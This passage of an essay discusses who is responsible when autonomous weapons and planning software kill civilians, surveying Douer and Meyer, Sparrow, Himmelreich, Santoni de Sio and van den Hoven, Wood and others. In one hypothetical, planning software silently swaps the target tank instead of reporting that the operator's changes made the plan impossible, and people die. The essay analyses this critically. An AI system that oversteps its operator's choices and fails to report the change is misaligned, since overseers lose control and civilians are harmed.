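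Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

Here Z is the action the whole system carries out, such as striking or not striking. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis, and Yₛ is the action it selects. H is Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits and is defined as H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain in advance and one bit when there are two equally likely outcomes. The vertical bar means "given". The score is 1 if the outcome is independent of everything the machine did, and 0 if the machine's part completely determines it.

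For a weapon that labels each object as a target or not and leaves the final choice to an operator, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X), where X is her choice and Y is the machine's label. Suppose the machine labels half the objects as targets and she departs from its label in 10 percent of cases, equally often in each direction. Strikes and non-strikes are then equally likely, so H(X) is one bit. The uncertainty about her choice given the label, H(X | Y), is −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9, or about 0.47 bits, so her score is about 47 percent. If she departs from the label only 1 percent of the time, her score is about 8 percent.

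Neither figure measures her share of the blame. In the first case she changed one outcome in ten, but the score is much higher than that because even occasional departures make her choices a good deal harder to predict.

The measure captures how far a person's choices vary independently of the machine. This is one kind of causal influence, but it leaves out the quality of her judgment and her power to intervene. An operator who decides by tossing a coin scores 100 percent because her choices can't be predicted from the machine's advice. She influences every outcome without using any judgment. Someone who always does the opposite of what the machine advises scores zero, because her choices are perfectly predictable from its advice, even though she reverses it every time. A conscientious supervisor also scores zero if she checks each attack carefully and always finds that the machine is right,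 even though she would have stopped a bad attack.

The model is more useful for predicting when a supervisor will add little. Douer and Meyer applied it to a simplified weapon, assuming that the operator is rational, knows how accurate the machine is, and has information of her own. If the machine is more than twice as good as she is at telling targets from other objects, her score falls below 20 percent. If the two are equally good, it is between 40 and 60 percent, and if they are equally poor, between 60 and 80 percent. The score also rises when she and the designers weigh mistakes very differently, for instance if she thinks killing a civilian is much worse than they assumed. She then has reason to rely less on the machine, even if it identifies targets better than she does.

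Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". Their model gives the same score to an operator who must approve attacks and one who can only veto them, because it leaves out time. The difference between the two roles would be large if the operator had five seconds per attack.

Douer and Meyer then tested the predictions on people in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019). Sixty students played factory inspectors, judging from the height of a rectangle whether an item was defective. A red or green light showed the machine's advice. The researchers varied how hard the rectangles were to tell apart and how accurate the light was. They calculated each student's measured responsibility from the student's choices, and afterwards asked the students to rate how much they thought they had contributed,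 from one to seven.

| Student's ability | System's ability | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility | Felt contribution (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The 47 percent in the last row matches the earlier example only by coincidence. Most of the predictions were fairly close. The exception was the group of weak students with an accurate system, who took on almost four times the predicted responsibility. They overestimated their own ability and would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and obeying the light. A second experiment, with 30 students, found nearly the same gap (43 percent against 12). An army that tried to raise its operators' scores could therefore end up with more mistaken strikes.

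The students judged their own contribution quite accurately, but that judgment depended more on their opinion of the system than on what they had done. When the system was accurate, they also agreed less strongly that a human "remains responsible". An operator might likewise feel less responsible as her weapon improves, even though her duties stay the same. However, sorting rectangles for small sums is very different from war, and nearly all the students were engineers or other undergraduates at one university.

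An investigator usually wants to know about one attack, not an average. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) therefore added two measures for single events. One estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person. The other measures how reasonable her action was by comparing its expected value with that of the best available option.

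In their example, a system reports a signal. The report alone would make a signal about 72 percent likely, but the person's own observation points strongly the other way, and together they lower the probability to 8 percent. She rejects the report, which turns out to be correct. Her share of the information is 79 percent. Although she caused the bad outcome, her decision was right given the evidence she had, and it scores 100 percent for reasonableness.

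This partly answers the problem of the coin toss, because an operator who tosses a coin will often pick the unreasonable option and receive a low score. But when the coin lands on the best option, she scores as well as someone who thought hard. To tell the two apart, an investigator would have to ask the operator for her reasons, which answerability requires anyway.

### An impossible post

Suppose a unit gives one operator twelve attacks a minute to check, and she fails to catch one aimed at a tank with families beside it. She had about five seconds for each attack, too little to examine it properly, and whoever designed her post could have worked that out beforehand. The designer also chose how many weapons she would watch and what they would do if she did not react, and so in effect decided that most attacks would go ahead unchecked. On this argument, responsibility for missing the families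 passes from her to the designer.

Similarly, if an army's procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, Kahn and colleagues attribute the resulting errors to decisions high in the organisation rather than to the operator's bias. Douer and Meyer add that calling an operator responsible for outcomes to which she contributed very little may expose her to unjustified legal liability and self-blame, and blame tends to fall on the nearest operator anyway.

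One can reply that she accepted the post. By sitting at the console, she allowed the unit to describe the attacks as supervised, and the unit might not have launched them otherwise. If she knew that she could not keep up with the pace, she was unable to stop the strike partly because she had chosen to take the post. She cannot simply plead lack of time, just as John cannot simply plead ignorance after throwing away the instruction booklet before he pressed the button.

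How much her acceptance counts depends on what she knew and whether she could refuse. A new operator may reasonably believe the unit's assurances, and a conscript may face prison for disobeying. After her first shift, however, she knows she could not check most of the attacks, and she can usually report this. If she does and her superiors change nothing, they can no longer claim ignorance. If she keeps quiet, she is answerable for her silence, though not for failing to recognise the families in five seconds. Her silence does not reduce the designer's responsibility, since two people can each be fully to blame for the same death.

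## Sharing a task between people and machines

An operator with only a stop button can let an attack go ahead or prevent it. If she plans the attack with software, she can also change the target, the time or the route, and the software adjusts the rest of the plan to fit. Planning this way gives her more influence, but it can produce a strike that nobody chose as a whole.

### What joint activity requires

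Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, start from how people work together. They define joint activity as an extended set of actions by people who are coordinating with each other. It requires the participants to agree to work together, be able to predict one another's actions, be able to redirect one another, and maintain "common ground", the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they share.

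*Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) holds that parties to a joint activity must respond to each other as well as work towards the same end. It gives the example of two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms, who are not playing a duet because neither responds to the other. Army units that follow a common timetable without further contact are not engaged in joint activity either. By this test, the drone in Zaporizhzhia shared no task with its operators after launch, because it had no radio.

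The agreement to work together is usually tacit. In one example, Bob does not know the way home from a party, so he follows Alice's car. Once she has agreed to lead him, she drives more slowly and avoids complicated short cuts. She must also tell him before she goes off alone, and he could fairly reproach her if she did not.

People working together must constantly maintain their common ground. During an army exercise that Klein, Woods and colleagues observed, a critical event appeared on the shared electronic map. The brigade commander called one of his staff to check that they had seen it, because the map could not show who had noticed.

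Machines can lose common ground with their operators without warning. Klein and colleagues describe a simulator study in which airline pilots entered a series of altitude limits for their descent into the flight computer. Air traffic control then moved them to a different runway. When the pilots entered the new runway, the computer deleted the altitude limits, which still applied. The only sign was that two indications vanished from the display. Of 18 experienced pilots, four never noticed or understood what had happened, and 12 of the other 14 could not recover before the aircraft broke the limits. A human co-pilot would have known that a new runway did not cancel the altitude limits. An operator who changes a weapon's target could just as easily assume that the limits she set for the old target still hold.

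### Coactive design

Engineers have tried to build these requirements into machines. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, argued that people should be able to see what a machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, added predictability to these two requirements and built a design method around all three. Designers break a task into subtasks and ask who can perform each one, how reliably, and who else could help. They use the answers to work out what each party must be able to see, predict and change.

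For an attack on a fuel tank, such an analysis might begin like this:

| Subtask | Who can do it | Who can help | What the helper needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find fuel tanks in aerial pictures | Software, with some errors | Operator, by checking doubtful cases | The picture as well as the label |
| Judge whether people will be nearby | Operator, from reports and local knowledge | Software, by marking houses and recent movement | The planned hour of the attack |
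| Find a route within the drone's range | Software | Operator, by ruling out areas | The route on a map, and the effect of each restriction |
| Decide whether the tank is worth the risk | Commander or operator | Software, by comparing other targets | The purpose of the attack |

The third row matters most for responsibility. An operator needs to be able to rule out an area and to see what the software will do as a result.

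Designers must also decide what a machine does when its operator does not answer a request for help. Johnson and colleagues built on an earlier robot that sent its operator a picture of an obstacle and asked whether it could drive through. If she did not answer in time, the robot decided by itself. That is harmless enough for a robot crossing rough ground, but a weapon with the same setting would be free to attack whenever its operator did not answer in time.

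Johnson and colleagues applied their method in a simulated robotics contest held by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Teams guided a humanoid robot through several tasks, including picking up a hose and attaching it to a tap. DARPA restricted communications to encourage teams to rely on autonomy. The researchers' team accepted a penalty for using more bandwidth so that its operator could stay involved, and it came first of 26 teams, with 52 points against 39 for the runner-up.

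The team tried to automate the hose task by recording a successful grasp and having the robot replay it, which failed repeatedly. The robot could not tell whether it had gripped the hose, and the operator had no chance to check during the replay. The team then let the operator pause the sequence and alter, repeat or skip any step. Over five runs they used 50 such sequences, and half needed some intervention. Eight still failed, but the team recovered every time.

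The contest did not isolate the effect of the design method, so the team may have won partly because of better walking software or a better operator. A robot that drops a hose can also try again, whereas a weapon's operator has to make her corrections before the attack begins.

### A strike that neither side proposed

Suppose an operator asks planning software how to destroy fuel in a district. The software proposes sending one drone over a hospital to attack a depot's north tank at one in the afternoon.

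She changes two items to protect civilians. She moves the attack to ten at night, when the depot workers will have gone home, and she forbids any flight over the hospital in case the drone crashes.

The software then replans. The only route that avoids the hospital is longer and puts the north tank out of the drone's range, so the software substitutes the south tank, which holds almost as much fuel. The south tank stands beside a row of houses. Most residents would have been at work at one in the afternoon, but at ten at night they are at home. The operator approves the revised plan, and the strike kills several of them.

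Neither of her changes would have caused these deaths alone. If she had changed only the hour, the drone would have hit the north tank in an empty depot. If she had changed only the route, it would have hit the south tank while most of the houses were empty. The deaths also depended on a rule that let the software substitute one tank for another instead of reporting that her changes had made the plan impossible.

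The operator approved a plan that named the south tank, so under the Pentagon's definitions she selected the target, and the weapon was semi-autonomous. But her approval does not show that she considered the houses. She chose the hour and ruled out the route, while the software picked the tank under a rule that somebody else had written. Perhaps nobody ever made the comparison that mattered, between the south tank at night and the north tank by day.

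Records could settle much of the question of blame. An investigator would need both versions of the plan, the operator's changes and her reasons for them, the rule that triggered the substitution, and the name of whoever approved that rule. The investigator would also need to know what her screen showed when she approved the plan, and for how long. If it showed the new tank and the houses on a map, and she had ten minutes to look, she is largely at fault. If it confirmed only her two changes, much as the flight computer confirmed the new runway, the designers are more to blame. If her commander had ordered that the software be set to find a substitute whenever it lost a target, he must explain why.

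If the unit has kept the same software and data, an investigator can also rerun the planner with only one of the changes and see which tank it picks. Nobody can do that with a human staff officer. But a staff officer could explain why he thought the south tank was acceptable, while the log of a substitution records only the rule that produced it.

### A collaboration or an instrument?

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks the humans in such a partnership are responsible. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2017), he accepts that machines can act in a limited sense, by pursuing goals, following rules, and deferring to someone who can stop them. But he says they cannot respond to criticism of their conduct, which he takes to be necessary for responsibility.

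Nyholm compares the machine to a child who robs a bank with an adult, at the adult's suggestion. The child holds the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We would hold the adult responsible. Nyholm sees a military robot the same way, because commanders set its goals and will stop using it if they dislike the results, and engineers update it to suit the commanders. He concludes that we should worry less about responsibility gaps and more about which of these people is most responsible.

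To find out, he asks who supervises the robot, who can start or stop it, whose preferences determine how it operates, who is best placed to watch it, and who broadly understands how it works. In the two-tank case, the operator could stop the attack, but the software followed its designers' preferences when it chose a substitute. The questions therefore identify the people to investigate but don't rank them.

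Nyholm's idea of supervision is also loose. A commander who stops using a robot after a bad strike has control over the next strike, but that doesn't help the people killed in the first. Nyholm has a good answer, though, to the claim that a machine's unpredictability excuses its users. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that works at random is still responsible for the harm it does. He allows that gaps in responsibility could appear if people lost control of a machine altogether.

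Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, agrees that people are responsible but denies that they collaborate with the machine. He argues that two parties must share an intention to do something together, and that supervision is not enough for that. For example, a passenger may use an automated car to get home while the car drives to an address, and neither needs to intend that "we" drive there.

Philosophers disagree about how much a shared intention requires. On Margaret Gilbert's account, each party takes on an obligation to the other, so only beings that can have obligations can share an intention. Michael Bratman requires only that each party intend that they act together, through plans that fit with each other's, and that both know this. Planning software comes closer to meeting Bratman's conditions than a car does, because it revises its plans to fit the operator's. Köhler leaves open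 whether some machines could meet these conditions, though he doubts that most will need to.

Köhler thinks responsibility comes from using something as an instrument, even if the instrument can act. Police and soldiers use attack dogs, and nobody thinks the dog's ability to act excuses its handler. The trainer must prepare the dog properly and warn users of the risks, and the handler must keep it away from bystanders. He thinks the makers of machines have stricter duties than dog trainers, because they have more control over what they make.

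This account of who is responsible is better because it does not require the operator, the engineers and the machine to form a group with a common purpose, and it gives each person a standard of care that they may have breached. But it must also cover shared planning. Planning software influences its user's choices, whereas a dog does not suggest whom to bite or explain why another suspect would be easier to catch. The software's makers therefore owe the user honest and complete proposals as well as a safe product.

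### Is the machine a teammate?

Klein, Woods and colleagues wrote in 2004 that no automation "today or on the horizon" could enter fully into the agreements people make with each other. They thought future machines might at best join in as a young child or a novice does, taking words literally and missing nuance. Part of that comparison is now out of date, because language models handle vague requests far better than the software of 2004 did.

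Better language does not remove the deeper objection. If Alice abandons Bob on the road, she has broken an agreement, and he can demand an explanation and perhaps an apology. Planning software never made such an agreement, so it breaks none when it swaps one tank for another without telling the operator. It may be able to produce an apology, but it loses nothing by apologizing and has no standing with the operator to restore. The people who built and bought the software have the duty to keep her informed. Calling the software a teammate hides their duty, and may also lead her to expect it to remember the limits, as the airline pilots expected of their partner.

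Engineers can reply that they use the word only as shorthand for a list of requirements. This is a fair defence of Johnson and colleagues' method, which depends only on what each party can do, see and change, and does not require the robot to promise anything. But "shared task" would describe the method equally well.

Researchers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, use the idea of a team to pursue meaningful human control, the disputed standard that people must keep enough control over force to be responsible for it. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (Van Diggelen, 2023) treats this control as a property of the people, machines and circumstances together, over a long period. People exercise some of it beforehand, for instance by confining armed ground robots to open battlefields, and some as events unfold. This fits the case of the two tanks, in which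 the decisive rule was written long before the operator sat down.

Van Diggelen also insists that people make all the moral decisions. In one arrangement, which he calls mixed control, the machine does the other work and the human takes over when she detects that a moral decision is needed. The weakness is that she may not detect it. Swapping the tanks looked like a technical decision about range, and it became a moral one only because of the houses and the hour. Van Diggelen counts any decision that affects human values, even indirectly, as moral, and by that definition almost every step in planning an attack qualifies. He suggests that machines could flag sensitive cases for people to decide, which would help in the tank example if the software knew that the houses were occupied.

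### Feeling responsible for the machine

Jonathan Alexander, a lieutenant commander in the US Navy, argues in *Conscientious Centaurs* (2025) that people who fight alongside autonomous weapons may become morally "enmeshed" with them. If the weapon kills unlawfully, the operator may feel that she did it and may suffer moral injury, which is lasting damage to a person's conscience from doing or failing to prevent something she believes is wrong.

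Alexander draws partly on the French philosopher Bruno Latour, who held that a person and a tool form a new actor when they pursue a goal together. In Latour's example, a chimpanzee with a stick gets a banana that neither could get alone. Alexander admits that this argument is open to attack, but he also offers more concrete evidence about soldiers. Bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan named their robots, sometimes held funerals for them, and on rare occasions risked their lives to protect them. Crews of remotely piloted aircraft also have mental health problems at similar rates to pilots who fly in person.

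None of this evidence comes from people who have used autonomous weapons. The bomb-disposal teams grieved for a machine they had worked beside, which is different from feeling guilty about what a machine did. In a drone crew's attacks, a person is involved in every stage. The experiments with factory inspectors also support the opposite conclusion, since Douer and Meyer's students felt they contributed less when the machine was accurate. Operators may feel little responsibility while the weapon works well and a great deal after it kills the wrong people.

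Feeling responsible is also different from being to blame. Alexander uses Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. Others should not blame him, but we would think less of him if he felt nothing. An operator whose screen did not show the houses may be in the same position as the driver. She would be answerable to the families but not accountable. An army that asks her to share tasks with weapons should expect to care for her afterwards.

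### When sharing makes the operator more responsible

Unlike an officer who only sets a goal, an operator who plans with software can know which tank will be attacked, at what hour, and which houses are nearby, and can compare this plan with other options before launching anything. If the software shows her that her changes have put the north tank out of range, and that people will be asleep beside the south one, she has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires. If she then approves the plan, she is responsible for all of it, including the parts the software drafted.

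Sharing a task with software blurs an operator's responsibility when the software hides the effects of her changes or leaves her no time to examine them. This gets worse when several people edit the same plan, since each may see only their own part. Software that learns her habits can also make it worse. Klein, Woods and colleagues warn that a machine that adapts to its user may become harder to predict. Suppose the planning software learns that she always rejects routes over a hospital and stops offering them. After a month, she no longer sees which tanks this rules out as targets, and she may have forgotten that the software now makes a choice she used to make.

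Her changes can also make her look more responsible than she was. The log shows her name beside the new hour and route, which an investigator may take as proof that she controlled the plan. But the changes also gave her a reason to check the plan again, because she knew it was no longer the one she had first examined. If she had time to look at it properly, she should have asked what else had changed.

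## Whether setting the goal is control over the outcome

An officer who only sets a weapon's goal doesn't see in advance which target it will attack. If it attacks a tank and kills people nearby, she can say that she chose neither that tank nor that moment, and that she would have stopped the attack had she known people were there. On Sparrow's argument, this excuse succeeds if the weapon is autonomous enough, and nobody else can be held responsible instead. Other philosophers reply that she had enough control to be responsible because she launched the weapon.

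### Sparrow's argument

Sparrow imagines a robot aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that the aircraft makes no mistake, understands the situation, and has a reason for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did the same would face war crimes charges.

Sparrow argues that armies should not use autonomous weapons. His first premise is that an army fights justly only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths it causes, especially those of civilians. His second is that the only candidates for responsibility when an autonomous weapon kills are its designers, the commander and the machine itself, and that it would be unjust or meaningless to hold any of them responsible.

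Sparrow gives two reasons for demanding that someone be responsible. He argues that an army that kills people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin. He also argues that if courts could not identify those responsible for war crimes, they could not prosecute them, which would be disastrous for the way armies fight. Sparrow allows that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is responsible, but he objects to weapons that typically have this result. He thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel mines.

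The designers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may not have been. If they warned the army that the machine might attack the wrong targets, the army accepted that risk by using it. A machine that learns from experience may also make choices that its designers could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares blaming the designers to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

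The machine is no better a candidate for responsibility, because it could be held responsible only if it could be punished. An army could lock a robot up or damage it, but Sparrow thinks this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy or remorse. A robot that could suffer like that would be a moral person. Its death would matter as much as a soldier's, so there would be no moral gain in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

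Sparrow concedes that if a weapon is autonomous only in the sense that nobody can always predict what it will do, using it is like using long-range artillery. A commander who orders artillery fire accepts the risk that some shells will land off target, and remains responsible for the decision to fire. Sparrow thinks the comparison fails for machines that are "really choosing their own targets", because the commander's orders influence what they do but do not determine it. He compares such machines to child soldiers. A child soldier makes decisions that the officer does not control, but does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment.

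Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, use Sparrow's example of child soldiers to argue against him. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group from northern Uganda, abducted children and armed them. Simpson and Müller think the group's leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for the killings those children carried out. It is negligent to give a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it, just as it is negligent to let a learner drive alone. Simpson and Müller accept that a nearly competent agent can sometimes leave a responsibility gap. In 1993 two ten-year-old boys murdered a toddler in Britain, and if their parents could not have foreseen it, nobody was fully responsible. But the parents had not armed the boys and sent them out to fight, as a commander does with an autonomous weapon.

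This is a strong reply, and Sparrow's argument also applies to few present weapons. It concerns machines with something like beliefs, desires and values, which they can revise for themselves. In 2007 he compared the autonomous weapons that then existed to other long-range weapons that may go astray. The drone in Zaporizhzhia, which had software to recognise a few kinds of object, is much more like a shell than a child. By Sparrow's own concession, whoever ordered that attack is responsible for the decision to launch it. Jacobin's *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), an interview with Sparrow, opens with a warning that AI increasingly directs weapons "with minimal human oversight". A weapon can lack oversight, as a shell in flight does, without having the autonomy his argument requires.

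Sparrow also finds it odd to treat autonomy as mere unpredictability, because armies want autonomous weapons to be more reliable than ordinary ones. But a weapon can be more reliable overall and still be less predictable in one respect. An autonomous weapon might hit the wrong thing in one attack out of a hundred, compared with one in three for artillery. A stray shell lands near its aim point, though, while the autonomous weapon's rare mistake could be anywhere in the area it searches. The commander can know both the error rates and where the errors might fall before she chooses which weapon to use.

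### Control over a risk

In Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, the surrendering soldiers die by mistake. A commander orders a drone to patrol a region and engage legitimate targets. It finds soldiers who are trying to surrender, wrongly classifies them as legitimate targets, and bombs them. Himmelreich grants Sparrow that responsibility requires control, but denies that the commander had none. On his definition, she controls an outcome if there is an order she can give such that:

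1. if she gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations; and
2. if she did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

A person who sets a weapon's goal controls the outcome only if it follows her order even when the details change. It is not enough for her order to make the outcome more likely. Suppose she orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time. She controls the bombing, although she never touches the weapon, because whether the compound is destroyed depends on whether she gives the order.

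When she orders the drone to patrol, she does not control whether it bombs these soldiers, because in some similar situations it would have found another target first, or no target at all. But she does control a broader outcome, in which the drone flies its patrol and bombs some target or none. That outcome occurs whenever she gives the order and never when she doesn't. Himmelreich calls it a "probabilistic outcome". Bombing the soldiers is one way this outcome can occur, so by controlling the outcome she controls the risk of such a bombing.

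To use invented numbers, suppose the officer could repeat the fuel-tank launch on 100 similar afternoons. The weapon would strike the north tank on 40 of them, the south tank on 35, some other tank on 20, and nothing on 5. People would die on three of the 100 afternoons. None of this would happen without her order, so she controls whether the district faces a 3 percent risk that somebody dies, but not which tank the weapon strikes or whether it strikes one at all.

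Most people would say that the commander is responsible for the deaths and not only for the risk. Himmelreich replies that three claims cannot all be true: that she did not control the particular bombing, that responsibility requires control, and that she is responsible for that bombing. Philosophers have rejected each of them. Some use a weaker notion of control, by which she did control the bombing. Others think people can be responsible for outcomes that depend on luck. Himmelreich rejects the claim that she is responsible for the bombing. He thinks that, strictly speaking, she is responsible for taking the risk.

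Himmelreich tries to show that having limited control over an outcome does little to reduce a person's responsibility for it. In one example, a killer starts a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer controls whether one of them dies but not which, yet nobody would excuse him. In another, the head of a mountain rescue service sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing that the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. This is the opposite of what the head of the service wanted, but others can still ask why the service took the risk, even if the decision was right and nobody deserves blame. Himmelreich concludes that the commander is answerable, and that whether she is also to blame depends on the evidence she had and the duties of her post.

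The example of the killer is of limited help because his machine is certain to kill somebody, while the drone may kill nobody. A more serious problem is that "some target or none" covers everything that can happen after the launch, so controlling that outcome amounts to controlling whether to launch. In the same sense, someone who posts a letter controls an outcome in which the postman either is or is not run over while delivering it. She has as much control as the commander, but nobody would hold her responsible for the postman's death, because it was a remote harm that she had no reason to expect. Himmelreich acknowledges that he has not said how improbable a result can be and still count.

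His argument therefore succeeds against the claim that the commander lacked control, but responsibility then depends mostly on what the commander knew and how large the risk was. He thinks commanders will usually know enough, because everyone knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people, armies test new weapons, and the standard of care rises with the stakes. This is convincing for familiar kinds of error, but less so for software that fails in ways the tests never revealed.

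### The deaths in Zaporizhzhia

On Himmelreich's definition, whether the Russian operators had control depends on how one describes the outcome. The narrowest description is that this drone killed those three people. CNN Brasil reports in *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) that the drone scattered fragments over the area when it hit the wall, and Moffett writes in *Faster, not wiser* (2026) that the three were running for shelter. If the wind had been slightly different, or if they had started running a few seconds later, they might have survived the same order. The operators therefore did not control the outcome under this description.

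But by the same test they did not control the destruction of the propane tanks either, because the drone failed to reach them. A marksman who misses his enemy and hits a bystander also controlled neither result, but nobody thinks that settles whether he is responsible. The narrow description therefore cannot serve as an excuse, because it would excuse the marksman too.

The outcome can be described more broadly as a drone carrying explosives flying by itself toward a gas station in an inhabited city, where it might explode at the tanks, or before reaching them, or not at all. In every similar situation, this would have happened if the operators launched the drone and would not have happened otherwise, so they controlled this outcome. It endangered people even if everything went as planned.

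But the outcome can be described too broadly. Suppose the outcome is that people near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia are in danger from Russian drones. That might have been true without this launch, since Russia was attacking the city repeatedly and this drone was one of about six. The second half of Himmelreich's definition would then fail, and each operator could say that his refusal would have changed nothing. Himmelreich avoids the problem by assuming that every officer has a separate area of command, which he admits is an idealisation. To find out what someone controlled, an investigator has to describe the outcome broadly enough to include the ways this flight could go wrong, but narrowly enough that it still depends on that person's order.

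Under such a description, the people who ordered the launch must explain why they sent what The Insider calls an experimental system into a city, and why they sent it to a gas station. Moffett likewise finds the main fault in the goal rather than the crash. He thinks treating all fuel canisters as targets is likely a war crime. How much blame each person deserves depends partly on facts that are not public, such as how often the drone crashed in trials and what its operators knew about those crashes.

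### Tracking and tracing

Himmelreich asks whether the result depended on the commander's order. *Meaningful Human Control Over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) asks instead whether the weapon's behaviour depends on people's reasons. It starts from a theory of ordinary action by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if it results from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is her own. Someone whose fear of open spaces stops him from going outside to save a life does not meet the first condition, because he does not respond to a reason he accepts. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but his way of deciding is not his own. The paper treats an autonomous weapon as part of how its users decide and act, so it applies similar conditions to the people and the weapon together.

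Their "tracking" condition requires the system to respond to the moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If there are children at the target, and the commander would regard that as a reason to hold fire, the system must detect them and hold fire. A good record does not prove that the system would do so. In one of their examples, a program learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies by detecting snow, which appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf. Software that learned to recognise fuel tanks from pictures of army depots might similarly be responding to fences and trucks.

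The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly blame her for its effects. The condition is not met if different people each have only one kind of understanding, as when the engineers know a weapon's limits but feel no responsibility for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but does not know the limits.

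Responsibility can also be traced back to an earlier choice. A driver who causes an accident while too drunk to control the car is responsible because she chose to drink, knowing that she would drive. In the same way, a pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's automatic systems will let him do his duty, and designers should make such checks possible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that military commanders can yet do the equivalent. They cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the enemy could tamper with the software and whether the staff could switch the weapon off in time, and a rule requiring commanders to consider all this does not ensure that they can.

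Himmelreich's account and the other account disagree about a case in which families arrive beside the fuel tank after the launch. On Himmelreich's account, the officer controlled the risk to them, because without her order there would have been no risk. On the other account, the attack was outside meaningful human control, because the weapon could not respond to the strong reason she had to call it off. Himmelreich describes his notion of control as demanding for the commander and the other as demanding for the weapon. The accounts are compatible, because his explains why someone must answer for a launch, while the other sets a standard that a weapon should meet before anyone launches it.

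Falling short of that standard does not excuse the officer. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin must accept that others will hold her accountable for the result. An attack can also meet the standard and still be wrong. They describe a commander who knows her weapon cannot comply with the law and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon tracks her bad reasons, and she is plainly culpable.

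The drone in Zaporizhzhia could not respond to people running past the gas station. If its operators would have wanted to spare those people, it failed to track the operators' reasons, but if the operators did not care who was there, it tracked their reasons well enough. Oddly, this means that the same drone on the same flight would be under better control with indifferent operators than with scrupulous ones. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can reply that the relevant reasons need not be the operators' own and may include those of lawmakers. Whether the drone was under control then depends on whose reasons count, which they leave to be settled case by case.

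### Extending the will or offloading it

Nathan Wood (2026), of the Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the tracking condition is too strict. He argues that he controls his office thermostat even though it can't respond to his reasons for setting it. If a sick colleague who needs a warm room visits and Wood forgets to change the setting, the fault is his, and the thermostat was still under his control. He also points out that the law requires the users of weapons, not the weapons themselves, to respond to reasons.

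Wood thinks people control a weapon by limiting beforehand what it can do. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to identify targets. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. An officer who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when civilians are unlikely to be driving heavy machinery. She can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Each limit prevents some mistakes. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules a weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. He thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not the firing loop.

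A weapon used in this way is a "will-extending" system. If an officer wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and sends a weapon that can do so, each vehicle it destroys is one she wanted destroyed. If the weapon hits a bulldozer instead, she still had control, much as a soldier has control when he throws a grenade into a building the enemy is firing from, knowing that civilians might be inside.

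A "will-offloading" system takes over the judgement itself. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. If analysts see its recommendation first and come to trust it more than themselves, they become "meat-robots pressing buttons", even though a human being approves every strike. A drone that nobody can recall may therefore be under firmer human control than software that only recommends targets. This usefully corrects the common view that a person who approves each attack is in control and a person who sets limits is not.

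The distinction between extending and offloading judgement fits ways of using a system better than kinds of system. Wood accepts that some recommendation software may help people judge better. Conversely, an officer using a weapon that could have extended her judgement offloads it if she accepts the default settings and the district that somebody else entered. Wood also assumes that armies act in good faith, and he excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, a capability the Pentagon has requested for some of its swarms.

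Wood's account of control is also somewhat inconsistent. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the weapon but uses that control negligently. Yet he also says that a machine extends a person's will only if she knows how to use it well enough to foresee its likely effects. The operators of an experimental drone might not know it that well, and it would be strange if their incompetence made the attack less theirs. Wood may be distinguishing control over a tool, which the blind shooter has, from responsible use of it, which the shooter lacks. He writes that choosing a risky tool means only "that one does not control outcomes". On the central question he therefore agrees with Himmelreich more than his language suggests. Setting the goal gives an officer control over what she sets in motion, and so over the range of possible results, but not over which of them occurs.

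### Whether the risk is tolerable

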